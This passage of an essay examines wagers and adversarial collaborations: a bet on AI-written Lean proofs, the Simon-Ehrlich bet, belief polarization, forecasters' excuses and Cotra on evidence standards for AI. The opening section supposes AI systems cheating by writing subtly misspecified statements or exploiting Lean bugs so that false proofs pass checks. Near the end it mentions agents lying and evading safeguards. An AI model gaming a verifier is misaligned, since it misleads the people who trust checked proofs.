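- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site, for example because it claims to settle a significant question.
- The proof passes Comparator, a program that checks whether a submission proves the theorem stated in a separate, trusted file without using forbidden assumptions.
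- The proof is nevertheless flawed, either because the formal statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a subtle flaw in Lean.
- Despite the experts' attention, it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover this.

These terms exclude flaws that people spot quickly, proofs that nobody important looks at, and mistakes in human-written proofs. They also exclude flaws that nobody ever finds, even though those would be the most worrying kind.

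Both bettors expect AI systems to try to cheat, and both expect more bugs in Lean. The programmer is betting that the community's tools are good enough to expose a false proof quickly. The amount of code makes that harder. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) recalls that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem.

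The terms don't name a judge, define "experienced" or "subtle", or say exactly when the 48 hours begin and end. A false proof from July 2026 shows why the timing could matter. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that someone published the proof on 25 July, another programmer reported the underlying bug on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. The researcher doesn't count this as the kind of case he means, because anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheating. But if something similar happened now, he could measure the time from publication to the bug report, while the programmer could measure it from when the experts began to read to when the first of them became suspicious.

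The two sides could also argue over what "misspecified" means. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. That leaves the written proof unchecked, but the Lean proof can still be valid, since a theorem may have two different proofs. Such a mismatch should count in the researcher's favor only if the formal theorem itself differs from the one OpenAI claimed.

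Sometimes the formal theorem openly differs from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses a large collection of papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, so these wouldn't be subtle flaws under the wager. A fairer contract would specify in advance the trusted statement for each important theorem and who has to approve it.

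The bet also doesn't measure how often Lean proofs are wrong. The researcher needs only one qualifying failure to win, just as Alexander needed only one good picture in ten. Suppose experts examine 290 AI-generated proofs during the year, and each has the same small chance of meeting all the other terms. A 0.24% chance per proof would make the bet even. If experts examine only 30, the chance would have to be about 2.3%. The researcher could therefore win even if more than 99% of the proofs were sound.

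Both bettors have said that a win for the researcher would mean a serious case of misalignment in the AI that produced the proof and an urgent need to strengthen Lean. They are less clear about what a loss would mean. If no proof has qualified by September 2027, it could be because AI systems didn't cheat, because experts caught them within 48 hours, or because nobody has noticed yet.

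## Why people keep their views after the result

The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a much more famous bet in 1980, which had a similar gap to the wager on Lean proofs. Its terms set out who would owe whom, but not what the loser should then believe. Ehrlich lost and paid Simon, but he didn't change his opinion.

### Five metals and ten years

Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, predicted famine and other disasters from population growth. Simon believed people would keep finding new supplies and substitutes. As Meadows (1991) tells it, Simon challenged anyone who thought the earth's resources were running out to name a resource and a date. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980. Simon would pay the difference if those quantities cost more in 1990, after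 inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

All five metals got cheaper. The $1,000 basket lost about 58% of its value, so Ehrlich paid $576.07. He said the bet "doesn't mean anything" and that the prices would still go up eventually. He also said he worried more about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb human damage. In a 2011 interview quoted in Sabin's *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013), he still expected society to collapse.

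Ehrlich had some reason to call the result uninformative. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, or $128 on a $1,000 basket. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him. Some observers explained to Meadows's readers that an oil shock had pushed metal prices to a peak just before the bet began.

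Simon was lucky, but 61.6% probably exaggerates how lucky. The 99 periods overlap, so one long rise in prices helps Ehrlich in many of them. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study of separate decades, which found that Simon would have won five of the ten bets by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. The result also depends heavily on the starting year. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) counts eight wins for Simon among the ten bets starting in the 1980s, but only four among those starting in the 1990s. One decade of metal prices was therefore weak evidence about scarcity, and would have been just as weak if Ehrlich had won.

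Meadows also describes a bet lost by an environmental sceptic, the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser. The NASA climate scientist James Hansen bet him $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record over land, at the ocean surface and in the lower atmosphere. 1990 set all three records. Ellsaesser answered, "I think he lucked out", and said his opinion had not changed. One warm year is also weak evidence, so an appeal to luck could be reasonable at the time, but it helped Ellsaesser keep his mistaken doubts about global warming.

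Simon and Ehrlich may also have chosen a poor measure. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. The grade of mined ore might have been a better measure, but Meadows notes that such figures were hard to find. Ehrlich would have preferred an environmental measure to metals, according to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, but he still predicted that the prices would rise.

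### Which assumption to blame

On its own, Ehrlich's theory about population didn't imply anything about the price of tin. He also had to assume that prices reflect scarcity, that ten years is long enough for scarcity to affect them, and that 1980 was an ordinary year to start from. These are auxiliary assumptions, the background beliefs people need to draw a prediction from a theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, and that people can't work out which to give up by logic alone.

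In practice, people blame whatever they were least sure of. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that resources are getting scarcer, and Ben is only 30% sure. Both are 60% sure that ten years is long enough for prices to show it, and they treat the two questions as independent. If both statements are true, prices will certainly rise. Otherwise there is a 50% chance. Prices then fall:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
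| Ada: resources are getting scarcer | 90% | 78% |
| Ada: ten years is long enough | 60% | 13% |
| Ben: resources are getting scarcer | 30% | 15% |
| Ben: ten years is long enough | 60% | 51% |

Ada gives up the ten-year claim and keeps most of her theory. Ben halves his confidence in the theory and hardly changes his mind about the ten-year claim. Neither has made a mistake, but each will probably think the other is making excuses.

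The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their theories this way. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) summarizes his distinction between a progressive path, where the revised theory accounts for the new evidence as well as the old, and a degenerative path, where supporters add awkward assumptions only to save the theory's core. Cowan and colleagues add that theorists tend to see their own path as progressive and their rivals' as degenerative.

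Ehrlich claimed that prices would rise "eventually" but gave no date, so no later price could count against his claim. Dehaene did better when brain recordings didn't show the second burst his side had predicted. He ran another experiment to check his explanation for the missing burst, though his rivals can dispute that experiment too.

### How one result can widen a disagreement

Suppose an AI model passes a reasoning test. Beforehand, an optimist put the chance that it can reason at 50%, and a sceptic put it at 10%. Both think a model that can reason would pass 90% of the time. The optimist thinks a model that can't reason would pass only 30% of the time, so by his estimates a pass is three times as likely if the model can reason. The sceptic suspects that the questions were in the training data and that the model memorized the answers. She thinks a model that can't reason would still pass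 80% of the time, so by her estimates a pass is only 1.125 times as likely (0.9 / 0.8) if the model can reason.

As with the Olympiad medal, each of them multiplies their old odds by their own ratio. The optimist's odds go from 1 (50%) to 3 (75%), and the sceptic's go from 1/9 (10%) to 1/8 (11%). The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 64, although both updated correctly.

A failure would have brought their estimates much closer, to 12.5% and about 5%. So only a result against the optimist could have ended most of their disagreement.

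They may agree about everything except the leak. Say that a model without reasoning passes 90% of the time if it has seen the questions and 20% if it hasn't. The optimist's 30% then implies a one-in-seven chance that the questions leaked, and the sceptic's 80% implies six in seven. With new, secret questions, both would use a ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If they had started with such a test, and the model kept passing fresh versions of it, their beliefs would have gone like this:

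| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0 |
| After one pass | 81.8% | 33.3% | 48.5 |
| After two | 95.3% | 69.2% | 26.1 |
| After three | 98.9% | 91.0% | 7.9 |

The first passed test widens the gap between someone at 50% and someone at 10%, because the same evidence moves the person at 50% further. It takes two more passed tests to bring them close together, assuming the tests are independent.

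Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use "parallel updating" to describe two people changing their beliefs in the same direction, as the optimist and the sceptic did. They show that people can also change their beliefs in opposite directions without reasoning badly. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. This can happen when the evidence depends on some background fact, such as who has white or whether a test leaked, as well as on the answer to the question at issue.

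Jern and colleagues tested whether 417 people recruited online reasoned like this. Participants learned how common four invented diseases were, then judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to. Next they saw two contradictory test results, and some had to say which was more likely to be accurate. Among those who did, when the unwelcome result pointed to a rare disease and was easy to dismiss, 43% became surer of their first answer, compared with 22% in a control group. When the unwelcome result was the more believable one, 63% became less sure, compared with 39%. Many participants still didn't respond as the mathematics required. The experiment makes rational polarization plausible, but it can't show that people in a real quarrel are reasoning well.

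This defence of stubborn people also has a limit. As in the debate about AI risk, a consistent person can't expect, before a test, that it will leave them more convinced. *Rational Polarization* points out that this follows from the standard rules of probability, but argues that those rules are too strict. Still, a sceptic who accepts the rules and can always predict that the next result will make her more sceptical either should already be more sceptical or is misreading the results.

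### Explanations found afterwards

Kahneman first noticed how quickly people explain away a bad result when he disagreed with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. He would get the result he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view and got the result she expected, he did the same. He called this quick ability to explain away a bad result the "15 IQ point benefit".

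His explanation is that people normally reason forward, from what they believe to what should happen. It is hard to see in advance how a theory could produce a result that seems to contradict it, so they accept the test. Once they know the result, it is much easier to work backward from it to a slightly altered theory. They think their only mistake was believing that the experiment would prove anything, and they don't feel that they are breaking a promise.

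Late in life, Kahneman found that he also kept his views after the evidence for them failed. A chapter of his *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioural priming, including one in which people walked more slowly after being made to think of old age. After other researchers largely discredited these studies, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he couldn't name one important opinion he had changed as a result. "The evidence is gone, but the beliefs are still standing", he said, and he concluded that people don't change their minds about anything that matters.

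This claim is too strong as a general rule. About a third of the people in the survey by Isch and colleagues reported that beliefs had changed, and Litt conceded his bet on mathematics papers years before the deadline. Kahneman's evidence also comes mostly from his own career. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Isch's co-authors, found a similar pattern in a much larger group. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from 284 experts and asked some of them beforehand how much particular outcomes should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than they had said they should.

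Tetlock described seven defences that they used. Here they are with invented examples, from someone who wrongly predicted that AI agents would book flights reliably by the end of 2029:

| Defence | What the forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | I assumed that airlines would let agents use their websites |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | A new law stopped companies from selling them |
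| It almost happened | They got 98% right, and we had agreed on 99% |
| Only the timing was off | They will manage it by 2031 |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast technology, so one miss means nothing |
| It was the right mistake to make | It was better to prepare too early than too late |
| The unlikely outcome occurred | I said 80%, and this was the other 20% |

Any of these defences could be true. For example, someone who makes predictions with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. But using them only after losing suggests bias. Tetlock's experts were quick to argue that a failed forecast had almost come true, but slow to admit that a successful one had almost failed.

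### Audiences and allies

It is easier to change your mind in private, but most of the people in these disputes are public figures. Stanford Magazine reports that *The Population Bomb* sold three million copies and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* some 20 times. Sabin thinks the ready audience for Ehrlich's and Simon's ideas encouraged them to make dramatic claims, and that their refusal to concede anything made their arguments worse. Simon, for example, liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, but didn't acknowledge that environmentalists' warnings had led to some of the laws that cleaned them.

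The bet itself made it harder for Ehrlich to concede. Conservative commentators have often cited it as proof that environmentalists are scaremongers, and they would have used an admission by Ehrlich against other scientists, including those warning about the climate. Litt had less to lose by conceding, since he made his name in mathematics rather than by predicting what AI couldn't do.

Allies can also object to the collaboration before there is any result to concede. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with the psychologist Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Both had to overcome objections from their own camps to working together. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition and became close friends, but each kept his basic attitude. Kahneman thought that beliefs about politics and religion come mainly from the people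 we love and trust, and that the reasons we give for them come later. If he was right, better reasons won't do much to change a person's mind while all their friends still hold the old view.

These accounts don't show how much of people's stubbornness has social causes. Kahneman and Treisman resisted each other's experiments at home, months before they had to present anything in public.

### Several years of joint experiments on memory

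One experiment may be too little to change a considered opinion. Cowan and colleagues describe a collaboration over several years between supporters of three theories of working memory, the small amount of information that people hold in mind while using it. One group thinks separate systems store and process information, so people should be able to remember letters while doing sums without getting worse at either, provided neither task is too hard. The other two groups think both tasks need attention and should interfere with each other.

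Participants saw some letters, did simple sums for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The researchers adjusted the difficulty until each person got about 80% right on either task alone. Doing both at once hardly affected the sums, as the first camp had predicted, but made people forget more letters, as the other two had predicted. A second study tested adults aged 18 to 81. Older people were as good as younger ones at prioritizing one task, but their performance fell more when they combined the tasks. One camp had not expected the first of these results but was the only one to have expected the second.

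No camp had predicted every result, and none gave up its theory. Cowan and colleagues write that the camps' differences "remain rather entrenched". The camps did change details of their theories, because each had to account for the same data, including results it would have preferred to ignore, and their predictions became more alike. Cowan and colleagues also suspect that any one camp, working alone, would have written up the same results in its own favour.

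This is the collaborators' own account, and nobody measured their beliefs. Later writing suggests that their views did not change much. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, by supporters of the first theory, praises the project for making researchers study each other's models in depth. It also says that most rival accounts share the core features of its own model and differ largely in detail. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, suggests that the theories may have different goals and explain memory at different levels, in which case the camps could agree on every result and still prefer different theories.

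Cowan and colleagues admit one mistake that made it easier for everyone to keep their views. The camps often had to make their predictions in a hurry, and had to predict every result, even where their theory implied little about it. It was sometimes impossible to document which predictions a theory depended on, so when a prediction failed, the theory's supporters could say it had only been a guess.

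### Revising the question or moving the goalposts

Changing a theory after a bad result can be honest. Cowan and colleagues give the example of a researcher who thinks eyewitnesses are rarely reliable. She ranks five kinds of police line-up, A to E, from most to least helpful to memory, and predicts reliable answers only in A and B. If witnesses are also reliable in C, she can add C to her list and still predict unreliable answers in D and E. She has then admitted an error and could be proved wrong again. If she later added D and E as well, without ever saying that she had been wrong about eyewitnesses, she would be moving the goalposts.

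One practical way to tell whether someone is inventing an excuse for keeping her view is to check whether she wrote down beforehand what she would infer from each outcome. Years before AI won an Olympiad gold medal, Christiano published what he would infer from such a win, so nobody could fairly accuse him of inventing an excuse when he kept most of his theory.

Ehrlich fails the test, and it would have been useful to him in 1980. If he had tried to write that a fall in prices would mean nothing, he would have had to accept that a rise would mean nothing either. If prices are more likely to rise when resources are running out, they must be less likely to fall, so a fall is at least weak evidence against scarcity, though it needn't count as much as a rise. Seeing this, Simon and Ehrlich might have looked for a better measure.

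An explanation first offered after the result can still be true. Critics were right that some of Apple's puzzles were impossible, even though nobody had written down beforehand what to conclude in that case. Barnett had already made his bet when he decided that one of its mathematics benchmarks was too easy. He was probably right too, and he still paid. People should treat a late explanation like any other new idea. Whoever proposes it should say what it predicts next and leave the original loss on the record.

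### Putting numbers on the inferences

Someone who says a result "would count against me" still hasn't said how much. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose treating a joint project as a series of belief updates rather than as a search for one decisive experiment. Researchers would score the rival theories on a common measure of evidence and add up the scores over time.

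In a simple version, each side states how probable its theory makes every possible result. If one side gave 80% to what happened and the other gave 40%, the odds in favour of the first side's theory double. If the first side gave 30% to the next result and the second gave 60%, the odds return to where they started. A newcomer can see that the evidence so far favours neither theory.

The two sides could also use the numbers to spot a bad test before paying for it. Suppose a pass is 90% likely if the model reasons, as the optimist believes, and 80% likely if it memorized the answers, as the sceptic believes. A pass would then hardly change the sceptic's mind, so they could write new questions before running the test.

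Cowan's three camps express their theories mainly in words and diagrams, and they thought it premature to spend time turning them into computer models, so a probability of 80% might be only a supporter's guess. A cautious supporter could also stay close to 50% on every prediction, which limits both the possible loss and the possible gain in score. The score also depends on the theory's auxiliary assumptions, so the losing side can still blame one of those. The proposal looks more useful for choosing experiments and keeping an honest record than for getting an individual to concede.

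### Whether agreement can come in time

Lucia Melloni, who co-led the consciousness experiment, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that opponents should agree beforehand to change their minds if the results go against them. But she wondered whether people can, and asked, "who is supposed to change their minds?" Kahneman thought it didn't have to be the opponents. He said the priming researchers never conceded, but their field is effectively dead because every graduate student knows not to stake a career on it.

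That kind of change can take many years, and Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, worries that we won't have that long with AI. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Scientists likewise demand evidence strong enough to convince people who started from very different beliefs, so they reach the truth later than an ideal reasoner would. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later.

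She thinks the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. She cites METR's trial of experienced programmers, where the design broke down within a year. The optimist and the sceptic would have a similar problem, because they need three clean tests to come within eight points of each other, and the developer may have replaced the model by the third.

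The opposing case is that these standards exist because people can't agree on whose speculation to trust. Outsiders can check whether a study was preregistered or has been reproduced, but they can't check whether a forecaster is wise. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued two years earlier that estimates of the existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the risk, but she is very sympathetic to their argument. She expects that governments that relaxed their demand for scientific evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

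Ehrlich's career supports both sides. Sabin credits him and other scientists with warnings that helped avert real disasters, and says that without scientists' alarm about the ozone layer, nations would never have agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage it. But Sabin also argues that Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine, which did not come true, later made it easier to dismiss warnings about the climate. A politician in 1970 would have had trouble knowing which alarms to believe. Strict standards would have screened out the famine forecasts but might also have delayed action on some of the real dangers.

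Cotra still thinks scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards for AI before it is too late. Some old arguments are already settled, such as whether people would connect AI agents to the internet and let them run unsupervised. Researchers can also study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. Her essay gives no probability for agreement among scientists, and a reader asked her for one. Her argument is strongest for measures that impose little burden and produce evidence themselves, such as requiring companies to publish their safety tests, because people can support those without first agreeing on how large the risk is. There is a better case for waiting for stronger evidence before a long halt to AI development, because a halt would do far more harm if the fears proved wrong, though waiting would be the worse mistake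 if Cotra is right about the danger.
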